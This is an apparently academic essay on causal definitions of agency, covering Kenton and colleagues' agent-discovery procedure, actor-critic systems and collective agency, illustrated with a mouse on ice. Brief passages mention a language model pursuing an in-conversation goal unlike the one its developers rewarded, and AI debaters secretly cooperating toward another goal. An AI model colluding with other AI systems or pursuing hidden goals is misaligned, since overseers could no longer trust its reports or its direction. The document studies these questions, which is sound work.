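Large language models are a borderline case with great practical importance. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these usually stay fixed when people use it, so in this respect the model resembles a frozen policy. But if a model is steering the mouse and a user tells it that the cheese is now usually on the left, it can start going left without retraining. MacDermott and colleagues put language models on the Gregorian level because the models learn much from human writing during training and people can teach them things in a prompt.

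Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on where one run ends and the next begins. If the whole conversation is one run, the policy maps everything said so far to the next reply, and it never changes. If each task in a long conversation is a separate run, the policy maps the current task to a reply, and what the model has learned from earlier tasks does change it. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) uses the second description, with a policy that changes between attempts while the weights stay the same. This seems the better choice for comparing models with animals, since a mouse's habits can adapt even if its way of learning stays fixed all its life.

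So a language model with frozen weights could still be an agent. But a change in its behaviour during a conversation isn't enough to show that it is one, because the model may be imitating text in its prompt. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* studies models whose prompt contains raw records of earlier attempts, each with the reward it earned, and finds that imitation influences behaviour more than the rewards do. If a prompt contained twenty records of a mouse going right, nearly all of them unrewarded, a model that adapts to consequences would try going left, while one that imitates would go right again. A fair test would keep the recorded actions and change only their rewards.

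An agent also has to notice that something has changed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared learning within the prompt to further training of the weights, using a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks. Of the methods used alone, learning within the prompt improved results most. But models with past experience to draw on looked things up less and often skipped inspecting the task and checking their work. Adding reinforcement learning that updates the weights helped restore these habits. This suggests that a model can adapt well to what its prompt contains and still miss a change it would have found by looking.

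Keshet (2026) raises a philosophical objection that doesn't depend on such experiments. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that language models are not agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires, because probabilities linking inputs to outputs fully describe their operation, reasons don't guide what they write, and picking a word at random from those probabilities isn't a choice. This may be right about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether a model adapts. A model that works this way can still switch plans when its input includes news about what its actions will do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, calls this kind of agency "functional" to separate it from any question of inner experience.

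A language model could also be part of two agents at once. The training process adapts the weights over weeks or months to earn reward. During a conversation, the model may adapt its plans in seconds, possibly in pursuit of a different goal. What its developers rewarded would then be a poor guide to that goal. To identify it, one would have to change the consequences of the model's actions during the conversation and see which changes lead it to act differently.

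## Finding decisions and goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues build a complete procedure from experiments that change the consequences of actions. The experimenter starts with a list of unlabelled variables, finds the arrows among them, and identifies the terminal edges, which mark what an agent cares about for its own sake. The result is a game graph that shows which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which of these belong to the same agent.

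The list must include mechanism variables, so for the mouse on the ice it has six entries: the mouse's choice D, its position X, its utility U, and their mechanisms D̃ (the mouse's habit), X̃ (the probability p) and Ũ (the probability q).

### Finding the arrows

To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every variable except V, then changes the value of W alone. If the probabilities for V change, W is a direct cause of V. If no change to W affects them, whatever values the other variables are fixed at, there is no arrow. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery. It gives the right graph almost by definition, since an arrow in a structural causal model means this sort of dependence. The method also works on graphs with cycles, because only one variable at a time can respond.

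For example, once the experimenter has put the mouse down on one side, the chance of cheese depends on that side but not on which way the mouse chose to go. So there is an arrow from X to U but none from D to U.

Arrows between mechanisms take longer to find because the mouse needs many runs to learn about each change. The table shows the habit of a mouse that learns perfectly and goes right whenever neither direction is better.

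| | Cheese on the right 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands where it chose 25% of the time | Right | Right (tie) | Left |
| 50% | Right (tie) | Right (tie) | Right (tie) |
| 75% | Left | Right (tie) | Right |

In the bottom row, the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves, so there is an arrow Ũ → D̃. In the right-hand column, it changes direction when the ice changes, so there is an arrow X̃ → D̃. An experimenter who tried only the middle row, where the ice makes the mouse's position random, would miss the arrow from Ũ, so experimenters must try every setting of the other variables before ruling out an arrow.

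Six variables form 30 ordered pairs, and seven of these pairs have arrows: D → X, X → U, one from each mechanism to its own variable, and the two into D̃. For the clockwork toy, every cell of the table would read "right", so no arrow would lead into D̃ and the experimenter would get an ordinary causal graph with no agent.

### Terminal edges

The mouse adapts both to the ice and to the cheese, but it cares where it lands only because of the cheese. To capture the difference, Kenton and colleagues call an arrow W̃ → Ṽ terminal if it has two properties:

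- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W has no further effects.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V has no effects.

A response that persists after W's effects are removed can't be due to those effects. If the response disappears when V's effects are removed, it must have depended on what V could bring about, unlike the swelling of the wooden plug.

To remove a variable's effects, the experimenter replaces the mechanism of each of its children with one that does not depend on that child's parents. The agent must know about this change. If someone secretly arranged for the mouse's position to have no effect on the cheese, the mouse would go on adjusting to the ice, and its position would look like a goal.

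The table already includes the settings needed to remove each variable's effects. When p is 0.5, the mouse's position is random, so its choice has no effects. When q is 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to find cheese on either side, so its position has no effects.

The arrow from the cheese's mechanism, Ũ → D̃, is terminal. U has no children, so there are no outgoing arrows to cut, and the bottom row shows the mouse responding to where the cheese is. That response disappears in the middle row, where the choice has no effects and the mouse goes right wherever the cheese is.

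In the middle column, where position has no effect on the cheese, the mouse goes right however slippery the floor is. It has stopped responding to the ice, so the arrow from the ice, X̃ → D̃, is not terminal.

The experimenter could also make these cuts by carrying the mouse to the right on every run or by putting cheese on both sides. One successful experiment is enough to show that a response persists without W's effects. But to show that it always disappears without V's effects, the experimenter has to try every way of removing them.

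### Reading off the labels

A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities connected by a chain of terminal edges, regardless of the edges' direction, belong to the same agent. The mouse example has a single terminal edge, Ũ → D̃, so D is the mouse's decision, U is its utility and X is a chance node. This is the diagram the modeller drew by hand at the start.

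The graph doesn't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it. A mouse that avoided cheese would go the opposite way in the four corner cells, but the experimenter would recover the same graph. The experimenter can tell the two apart only by looking at the mouse's habits.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* raises a related difficulty with treating utilities as variables. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible. If a graph has a utility node for each agent, the two nodes' values are linked logically rather than causally, so nobody could change one while holding the other fixed, as leave-one-out discovery requires. The paper therefore treats a utility as a function of the ordinary variables, here the number of bicycles.

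The labels also depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. If only correctness is left out, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility. Each description is reasonable, since somebody chose the blueprint to get the right thermometer, and wanted the right thermometer to get correct readings. "Utility" in such a graph therefore means only the last variable in the model that the agent was aiming at, which may not be its final goal.

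### Five assumptions

Detecting a decision requires fairly weak assumptions. The model must include either the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and whichever is included must matter enough to the agent to affect its behavior. The experimenter must also be able to make a change that would alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to learn of that change. Under these conditions the experimenter will find the decision, but may also mistake other variables for decisions. To guarantee a fully correct graph, Kenton and colleagues make five stronger assumptions.

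| | Assumption | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. The effects of its decisions on its utilities tie them all into one group, separate from every other agent's group. | The experimenter could miss an agent, split one in two or merge two into one. |
| 2 | After any change to the mechanisms, every agent does the best it can in every situation, given what the others do. | An agent could have a reason to adapt and fail to do so, and the experimenter would miss an arrow. |
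| 3 | When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order. | An agent could switch for no reason and seem to respond to whatever the experimenter had just changed. |
| 4 | Terminal edges enter only the mechanisms of decisions. | Something that isn't a decision could look like one. |
| 5 | The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way, or set it to any constant value if it has none. | Some of the necessary experiments would be impossible. |

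Perfect adaptation is the hardest assumption to accept for real systems. With p at 0.75, going right gets the mouse one more piece of cheese per hundred runs than going left if q is 0.51, and one fewer if q is 0.49. The perfect mouse in the table would change direction between these two floors, but a real mouse might never notice the difference. So when an animal or a program fails to respond, the experimenter can't tell whether it doesn't care or hasn't learned. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues therefore say only, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, that a mechanism that adapts "may" belong to a decision, and they reserve exact criteria for ideal game-theoretic players.

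In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues also assume that the model's equations have exactly one solution under every intervention. Games with several equilibria break this assumption, but this is less of a problem than one might expect, because the experimenter tests what one decision rule responds to while holding every other rule fixed. Only one agent is then choosing, so there is no equilibrium to select. This requires the experimenter to be able to dictate the policies of all the other agents.

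### Why the recovered graph is correct

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under the five assumptions, the experimenter recovers the true game graph. Leave-one-out discovery directly finds the arrows into chance and utility nodes. To find the information links, the experimenter imposes a decision rule that uses everything the agent observes, so that each observed variable shows up as a cause of the decision.

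For a true decision D, the first assumption guarantees a path from D to one of the same agent's utilities, U. The experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it and stops D from affecting any variable off the path. U is then 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0, so the agent chooses 1. Next the experimenter inverts the last step, so that U is 1 only if the agent chooses 0, and the agent switches to 0. It would do so even if U affected no other variable. But if D loses its effects, all decision rules are equally good, and the agent keeps to the first rule in its order. So Ũ → D̃ is a terminal edge, and the experimenter labels D a decision and U a utility.

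We still need to show that no other variable gets these labels. Suppose W is not a utility, and the experimenter has removed its effects and fixed every mechanism except W̃ and one decision rule. Changing W̃ can't alter any agent's expected utility, so no agent has a reason to change its rule, and no terminal edge leaves W̃. A chance node is therefore never labelled a utility.

There is no such argument for decisions; the fourth assumption is simply that a chance node never passes for one. This makes the theorem weaker than it first appears, because someone investigating an unfamiliar system wants to know whether apparent decisions are real ones. One could reply that being a decision means responding for the sake of downstream effects, which would make the assumption close to a definition.

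Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* points out that every variable counts as a perfectly rational agent if its utility is allowed to be constant, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything. Requiring a response excludes this case.

The last step groups the variables by agent. Terminal edges link only utilities and decisions that belong to the same agent, and under the first assumption they link all of that agent's utilities and decisions into one group.

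### From the game graph back to the mechanisms

A modeller who already has a game graph can work out the mechanised graph without experiments. The modeller first gives every variable a mechanism. Then, for each decision D, the modeller uses the s-reachability test to find which other variables have mechanisms that matter to the choice, and draws an arrow from each of these mechanisms to D̃. If utilities have no outgoing arrows, as in most such diagrams, an arrow from a variable's mechanism to D̃ is terminal exactly when the variable is one of the agent's own utilities and lies downstream of D. In the mouse's graph, both X and U pass the test, but only U is a utility, so the modeller gets the same mechanised graph as the experimenter.

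Translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original, as long as the game graph satisfies the assumptions. Starting from a mechanised graph, the round trip can lose an arrow. Suppose a lamp follows the cheese, and the floor melts more easily under the lamp when the cheese is on the right. The more often the cheese is on the right, the more often the mouse slips, so the mechanised graph has an arrow Ũ → X̃. A game graph cannot represent this arrow because X is a chance node, so translating back gives a mechanised graph without it.

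Kenton and colleagues therefore add two conditions for this direction. The mechanised graph must be one that a game satisfying the assumptions could produce, and any mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism must also have an incoming terminal edge. In effect, only decision rules may depend on other mechanisms. They conclude that an analysis of incentives based on the game graph alone is reliable only if nothing influences the mechanisms of the chance and utility nodes.

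### A keeper who baits the mouse

The first assumption excludes agents that share a utility. It also excludes an agent whose actions can help it only by changing what another agent does. Suppose a keeper decides where to put the cheese, and the mouse has to choose a direction without seeing it. The keeper only wants the mouse to end up in front of a camera on the left. The mouse's utility depends on both choices, but the keeper's depends only on where the mouse ends up.

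The keeper does best by always putting the cheese on the left. Once the mouse has learned this, it heads left and ends up there 75 percent of the time. If the cheese were always on the right, the mouse would end up on the left only 25 percent of the time.

But to find out what the keeper's rule responds to, the experimenter has to hold the mouse's habit fixed. The keeper then has no influence over where the mouse goes, and no reason to prefer one place for the cheese over another, even if someone moves the camera to the right. No arrow enters the keeper's mechanism, so the experimenter correctly identifies the mouse as an agent but mislabels the keeper's choice and utility as chance nodes.

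If the mouse's utility likewise depended only on the keeper's choice, neither the mouse nor the keeper would have a reason to respond to anything, and the experimenter would find no agents.

This case has the same structure as one that Kenton and colleagues describe abstractly. They think the mechanised graph is accurate, since it shows the keeper's rule affecting the mouse's rule and, through that, the keeper's utility. The error arises when the experimenter infers the labels from the graph. The experimenter could detect what the keeper is doing by leaving the mouse free to learn. If the cheese follows the camera to the right a few weeks later, the keeper is using the cheese as bait. But several things would then be changing at once, making it harder to work out which responses are direct. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to exploit this kind of influence and how to extend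 the procedure to them.

### What the experiments cost

In the discussion under a summary of his paper with colleagues, Zachary Kenton roughly estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but each pair needs many experiments, because an arrow may show up only under particular settings of all the other variables. The number of those settings grows exponentially with the number of variables.

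If each of the mouse's ordinary variables has two values and each mechanism has three, there are 540 ways to fix five of the six variables and observe the remaining one. Each of these experiments must be run enough times to estimate a probability. With 20 two-valued variables, the number of experiments rises to about 10.5 million.

Mechanisms usually have far more than two or three values. Under the fifth assumption, the experimenter must be able to make a variable depend on its parents in every possible way. A yes-or-no variable can depend on three yes-or-no parents in 256 ways, and on five in more than four billion.

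Some graphs can be found with far fewer experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count each choice of which variables to randomise as one experiment, however many runs it takes. Then log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables if there are no cycles, hidden variables or bias in how the sample was selected, and if one experiment can randomise many variables at once. For 16 variables that is 5 experiments, compared with 15 if each randomises only one variable.

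This suits the ordinary variables, whose graph has no cycles, but not the decision rules of agents that respond to one another. In *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models*, Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2022) show that the experiments needed then depend on the largest group of variables in which each affects all the others, directly or indirectly. In the worst case, there must be at least as many experiments as variables in this group, and at least one experiment must intervene on all but one of them at once. If ten firms all set their prices in response to one another, an experimenter may need ten experiments, including one that sets the pricing rules of nine firms.

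Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods usually rely on extra assumptions. Many rely on the assumption that a cause and its direct effect are always correlated, which can fail in the mouse example. If an experimenter picks p at random from 0.25 and 0.75, and q from 0.1 and 0.9, the mouse goes right in half of the cases where the cheese is usually on the right and in half of those where it is usually on the left. The mouse's habit is therefore uncorrelated with the cheese's usual location. It is also uncorrelated with the slipperiness of the ice, although the two together determine it completely. A method that drops the arrow between any two uncorrelated variables would delete both arrows into D̃ and fail to detect the agent.

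Kenton suggests making the procedure less demanding by merging variables into coarser ones. He expects the merged variables to still show whether there is an agent, but not how many agents there are or which variables are decisions. He says he has no results to support this.

Finding evidence of one agent also takes much less work than mapping a whole system, where most of the work is proving that arrows are absent. Four of the nine cells in the table are enough to make a good case that the mouse is after the cheese. The mouse follows the cheese from one side to the other on the usual ice, but not on ice that makes its choice irrelevant.

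### Which variables are mechanisms?

All of this assumes that someone has already divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. Ryan Carey's questions about reflexes and ants are part of a wider objection that physical systems don't come divided in this way. To apply the definition to an animal or a machine, we would have to know which of its physical features make up its policy, and whether the things that shape the policy count as representations of its actions' effects.

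The division can determine whether the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) observes that one can draw the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables. The procedure finds an agent only in the version with them, although the mouse is the same in both.

Tom Everitt replies that repetition provides a natural division, and points to an appendix of the paper. The appendix describes a program that repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine and receives a reward. In each round, the choice affects the reward. The program's rule in round two also depends on the choice and the reward in round one, and this reward depends on how the machine pays out. Leaving the events of round one out of the graph reduces the path from the payout mechanism through the first reward to the second rule to a single arrow. The last step merges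 each mechanism in round one with its counterpart in round two. Intervening on a merged mechanism means changing it in both rounds, and observing it means observing it in round two. The resulting graph has one choice, one reward and a terminal edge from the reward's mechanism to the program's rule.

This answers much of the objection. When a situation repeats, a mechanism is the stable pattern in how a variable depends on its parents, and the experimenter can measure it by counting how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the ice is equally slippery on every run for a month. Its slipperiness is then a mechanism, and a mouse that changes direction after the ice has changed has adapted its policy. If the slipperiness varies from run to run and the mouse can see it each time, the slipperiness is an ordinary variable with an information link, and a mouse that goes left on treated ice is following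 the same policy as before. The two models therefore reflect a real difference in the mouse's situation.

Repetition also resolves Carey's question about representations, at least for agents that learn by trial and error. The program's rule depends on rewards it actually received, so nothing inside the program has to represent the future. The question remains for an agent that adapts because it is told the news or because it thinks ahead. The experimenter has to know that the agent understood the news to be about what its actions will do.

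The procedure also rules out some bad divisions. If the experiments reveal an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, or a variable without exactly one mechanism, the experimenter must start again with a different division. But this check doesn't help to choose between two divisions that both pass, such as the two ways of dividing a conversation with a language model into runs.

In a critique posted below Kenton and colleagues' summary, Roman Leventov identifies agents for which the reply fails. People can change their policy mid-run in response to a single event, and others who know this will take it into account. The mechanism then depends on an ordinary variable in the same run, which the procedure doesn't allow. A modeller could treat the event as an observation and the change as part of a larger, fixed policy, but if that policy covers everything the person could ever learn,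 nothing they do counts as adapting.

One-off decisions are harder still. A government considering whether to join a monetary union has no earlier rounds to merge. We can ask what it would have done if the consequences had been different, but we cannot measure its decision rule by counting its choices. Leventov argues that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it, or observe it except through its ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues come close to agreeing when they advise modellers to use only variables, including mechanisms, that they know how to measure and change. Software in a simulator meets this standard far more easily than a government does.

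*Agency from a causal perspective* mentions another way to distinguish mechanisms from ordinary variables, which doesn't require the situation to repeat. A mechanism is coarser than its ordinary variable, just as the way the mouse tends to go is coarser than the way it went this time. This gives an order among variables that someone has already chosen, but it doesn't help to choose them.

The claims for the procedure have become more modest since 2022. The abstract published with the journal version (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*) refers to discovering "the presence of agents" from data, given a set of variables and under certain assumptions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes the algorithm as theoretical and not usable in practice.

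Everitt doesn't regard this as a serious loss. In the discussion of the summary, he first wrote that it is almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms exist, then conceded that this was slightly too strong. He cares mainly that someone could run the experiment in principle. People who disagree about a diagram can then ask what would happen if a particular mechanism changed, instead of arguing about what a system "really" wants.

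That works well when people disagree about facts, such as whether the thing on the ice is a mouse or a clockwork toy. It works less well for the spinal reflex, because Carey and Everitt could agree about exactly which changes would alter the reflex and still disagree about whether it is a policy.

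## One agent or several

Two people can agree about the result of every experiment and still draw different diagrams if they start with different variables. A researcher who leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's choice and position will label position as the utility and conclude that the mouse likes the right-hand side. The same mouse will seem to like the left in a room where the cheese is usually on that side.

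A second researcher records position and cheese but leaves out the choice. When the cheese moves from mostly right to mostly left, the share of runs that end on the right falls from 75 to 25 percent, so the procedure labels position as a decision. Kenton and colleagues give the general rule that if the model omits the true utility, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities, and if the model omits a decision, the procedure labels that decision's direct effects as decisions. The two researchers don't contradict each other, because the first uses X̃ for the way position depends on the choice, and the second uses it for how often the mouse ends up on each side.

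Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point to everything that makes a system an agent. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these properties requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's boundary can include a stick they are holding or leave it in the surroundings. A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' remark that finding an agent depends on the choice of variables.

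Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. It does show that the question "is this an agent?" is incomplete until someone specifies which variables and which changes count. But they also call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The researcher who left out the cheese would wrongly expect the mouse to head right in the other room too, while someone with the full model could have predicted what it did. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, though they mention predictive power as one possible standard.

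### An actor and its critic

The choice matters in practice for a common kind of reinforcement learning system, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor learns to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, while the critic learns to make its predictions match the rewards that follow.

Suppose such a system steers a toy mouse on the usual ice and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. A well-trained critic predicts 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left, so the actor goes right. If the cheese moves permanently to the left and training continues, the two predictions swap and the actor goes left.

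In 2019, Paul Christiano used a system like this to question whether incentive analysis is reliable. The critic is the only agent in the relevant diagram. Its decision Q is the list of predictions, and its utility is W = −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the predicted reward for the chosen action. The action A, the toy's position S and the reward R are all chance nodes. Neither S nor R lies on a directed path from Q to W, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on either. The diagram therefore implies that the system isn't trying to influence the toy's position or the amount of reward, even though the system sends the toy wherever the reward is and redirects it when the reward moves.

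Kenton and colleagues trace the error to the diagram. The actor adapts too, since it would choose differently if its utility depended on the predictions in a different way. One terminal edge links the actor's choice to the predicted reward Y, another links the critic's predictions to W, and no terminal edge joins the two pairs, so the procedure finds two agents. The actor responds to the cheese only through the critic. If someone held the predictions at 0.70 and 0.30, the actor would keep going right wherever the cheese was.

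Even the correct diagram doesn't explain the system's behavior. The criterion for instrumental control incentives was meant for a single agent, and it reveals no incentive to influence the toy's position when applied to each agent in turn. The actor can change the position, but its utility is the predicted reward, which the position doesn't affect. The critic's utility does depend on the position, but no arrow leads from its predictions to the action, because the actor responds to the critic's general rule rather than observing its prediction on a particular run. Kenton and colleagues say that such systems need a new concept of incentive that covers influence the two agents exert together.

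They also offer a simpler diagram, A → S → R, which leaves out the critic and both original utilities. The reward is now the utility of a single agent.

| Diagram | Decisions | Utilities | Incentive to influence the toy's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic as the only agent | Predictions | Accuracy | No |
| Actor and critic | Action; predictions | Predicted reward; accuracy | None for either agent alone |
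| Coarse | Action | Reward | Yes |

The bottom row matches what the system does, but Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for why leaving out the critic is acceptable when leaving out the actor's agency is a mistake.

### Two agents with one utility

The procedure can also find too few agents. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot always receive the same reward. Only the human knows what earns the reward, so the robot has to learn this from the human's actions. Kenton and colleagues consider a version in which each makes two decisions. All four decisions respond to the same utility for its own sake, so terminal edges join them into one group and the procedure reports a single agent. Their first assumption excludes this case.

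They suggest that a later version of the procedure might distinguish one agent from several by looking at how the decision rules depend on one another. How the human should signal a preference depends on how the robot reads signals, and how the robot should read them depends on what the human does, so their decision rules form a cycle. A single agent that remembers its earlier observations and actions would not have such a cycle among its own decision rules.

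Merging the human and the robot into one agent is harmless when the aim is to find the best joint plan. The 2016 paper shows that the problem reduces to one for a single planner, and *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) specifies what the planner chooses. Like the robot, the planner doesn't know what the human wants. At each step, it picks an action for the robot and a decision rule that gives the human's action for each thing the human might want.

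Merging the human and the robot into one agent is riskier when the diagram is used for prediction. Suppose the human wants soup or salad with equal probability, and can signal which only by putting out a bowl or a plate before the robot cooks. A single planner would settle on a code, such as a bowl for soup, and the robot would always make the right dish. But suppose the human always puts out a bowl and the robot always makes soup. The human can't do better by changing the signal, because the robot ignores it, and the robot can't do better by attending to a signal that never varies. They succeed only half the time, though a diagram with one optimal agent would predict that they always succeed.

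### When one agent can stand for a group

The actor and critic act like one agent even though their utilities differ. The human and robot may not act like one agent, despite sharing a utility. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, offers a single test for both cases. A group counts as a collective agent if a coarser model that replaces the group with one agent correctly predicts what the group does, including after interventions.

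The test uses causal abstraction, a relation under which a coarse causal model gives the same answers about interventions as a detailed one. Comparing the two models requires three translations:

- Each coarse variable stands for one or more detailed variables, and no detailed variable belongs to two coarse ones. Some detailed variables may be left out.
- A function τ converts the values of the detailed variables V into values of the coarse variables V*.
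- A function ω converts changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the coarse mechanisms.

The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

P(τ(V)) in the detailed model after y = P(V*) in the coarse model after ω(y)

Intervening on the detailed model and translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and applying it to the coarse model. The probabilities must also agree when nobody intervenes. If the detailed model has several equilibria, the coarse model must produce the same set of distributions. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of the coarse mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the detailed ones.

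Two agents that want exactly the same thing may still not form a collective agent. Suppose two mice share any cheese they find, and can get it only by pushing a door together. There is one piece behind the left door and two behind the right. Both mice pushing right is an equilibrium, but so is both pushing left, because a mouse that switched doors alone would leave both with nothing. A single agent controlling both mice would always choose right. The detailed model therefore has two solutions (if neither mouse randomizes) and the coarse model has one, so the mice are not a collective agent.

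Jørgensen and colleagues use an abstract game with these payoffs to show that the answer changes if the players reason differently. If each mouse assumes that the other will adapt to whatever it does, each pushes right and the single-agent model is correct. So whether a group acts as one agent depends on both what its members want and how they choose.

The same test justifies the coarse model of the actor and critic. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that the toy ends up on the right if the action is left or right, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward on the left and on the right. The critic does best by predicting the true expected reward of each action:

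Q(left) = (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁  
Q(right) = (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁

On the usual ice, these come to 0.30 and 0.70, and the actor picks the larger. An agent that cared directly about reward would compare the same two numbers and make the same choice, for any values of s₀, s₁, r₀ and r₁. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one and that the coarse model's single agent maximizes reward. This answers Christiano's puzzle, because the coarse diagram is the one in which the system has an incentive to influence the toy's position.

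The result covers changes to the ice, the reward and the action, but not to the critic, which has no counterpart in the coarse model. If someone fixed the critic's predictions at 0.30 for right and 0.70 for left, the actor would go left and usually miss the cheese, and the coarse model could not represent the cause. The proof also assumes that the critic's predictions are always correct. If the critic is still learning about a change, the system may pursue a reward that is no longer there.

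### Ruling out a new agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot form an agent. Suppose a coarse model is a strong abstraction of a detailed one, and consider a coarse variable that might be a decision. It cannot be the decision of an agent that adapts if two conditions hold:

- None of the detailed variables it stands for changes its rule in response to other mechanisms.
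- The coarse model keeps every distinction among the values of the variables that feed into it.

The proof compares any two settings of the other coarse mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting results from some detailed intervention. The parts don't adapt, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way under both settings. The second condition ensures that this remains true after translation to the coarse model, so the coarse variable doesn't adapt either.

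The second condition is necessary because discarding information can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a toy with a light sensor always rolls towards the cheese, and the coarse model records only that the cheese is in view, not which side it is on. If the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 90 to 10 percent, so does the chance that the toy rolls right. The toy then seems to have adopted a new policy, because its observation in the coarse model hasn't changed.

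The proposition supports half of what Kenton expects, which is that merging variables will not change whether a system contains any agents. It does not cover groups whose members adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate fails if the opponents are working together towards some other goal. This proposition could rule out such cooperation only for debaters whose policies never respond to anything else in the system, and a debater that learns its opponent's habits would violate the first condition.

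### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Exact abstraction is a demanding standard, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how nearly a group meets it. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen *i* of country *c* has the utility

U = a_ci q_c − b_ci q_c² − d_ci Q²

where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five. The citizens benefit from some pollution at home, but too much of it harms them, as does pollution anywhere. An intervention lowers citizens' taste for pollution, a_ci, as a tax or a campaign might.

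In the coarse model, each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form, A_c q_c − B_c q_c² − D_c Q². A neural network learns to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and the countries then play a Nash equilibrium. After training on 1,000 interventions, the model was tested on predicting pollution under 500 new ones. The baseline predicted that the interventions would change nothing.

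They tried three voting systems. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels citizens want. Under random dictatorship, one citizen drawn at random chooses the level.

| Voting system | Improvement on the baseline | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model |
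|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The errors are averages over interventions, added up across the five countries.

To see why the systems differ, suppose a country with no neighbours has three citizens who want pollution levels of 1, 2 and 6, and each citizen's utility falls with the square of the distance from their ideal level. Maximizing total utility gives a level of 3, and choosing the median gives 2. In both cases the country behaves as if it had a single ideal level. A random dictator gives 1, 2 or 6, depending on the draw, so the country behaves as if it had a different personality at each vote.

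Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the country model is an exact abstraction by construction, because the citizens' utilities add up to an expression of the same form as the country's utility. The error remaining in the 95.0 percent result comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed in advance that a country using median voting would fit a utility of this form.

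Even so, the fit is weaker evidence of agency than it looks. The neural network can adjust A_c/B_c for every country after each intervention. For any five pollution levels, some values of these ratios make those levels the equilibrium, even with D_c/B_c held fixed. The network also sets each country's ratio using the preferences of all 1,000 citizens, including foreigners. A low error therefore shows that a network can learn how pollution depends on preferences, which might also be true if the countries weren't much like agents. A stricter test would make each country's preferences depend only on its own citizens, and check whether the model still predicted how the country reacts when its neighbours change.

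The random dictator's score also depends partly on how the simulation measures error. The country model predicts one level for each country, so even a perfect forecast of the average would usually miss the level a particular dictator picks. The abstraction condition compares probabilities instead, and a coarse model with randomly drawn preferences might come closer to meeting it.

### From voters to AI agents

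The simulation illustrates that the same population can be easy or hard to treat as one agent, depending on the rule that combines its members' choices. This also applies to AI systems, so someone who assessed each AI agent separately would not learn how easily the group can be treated as one agent.

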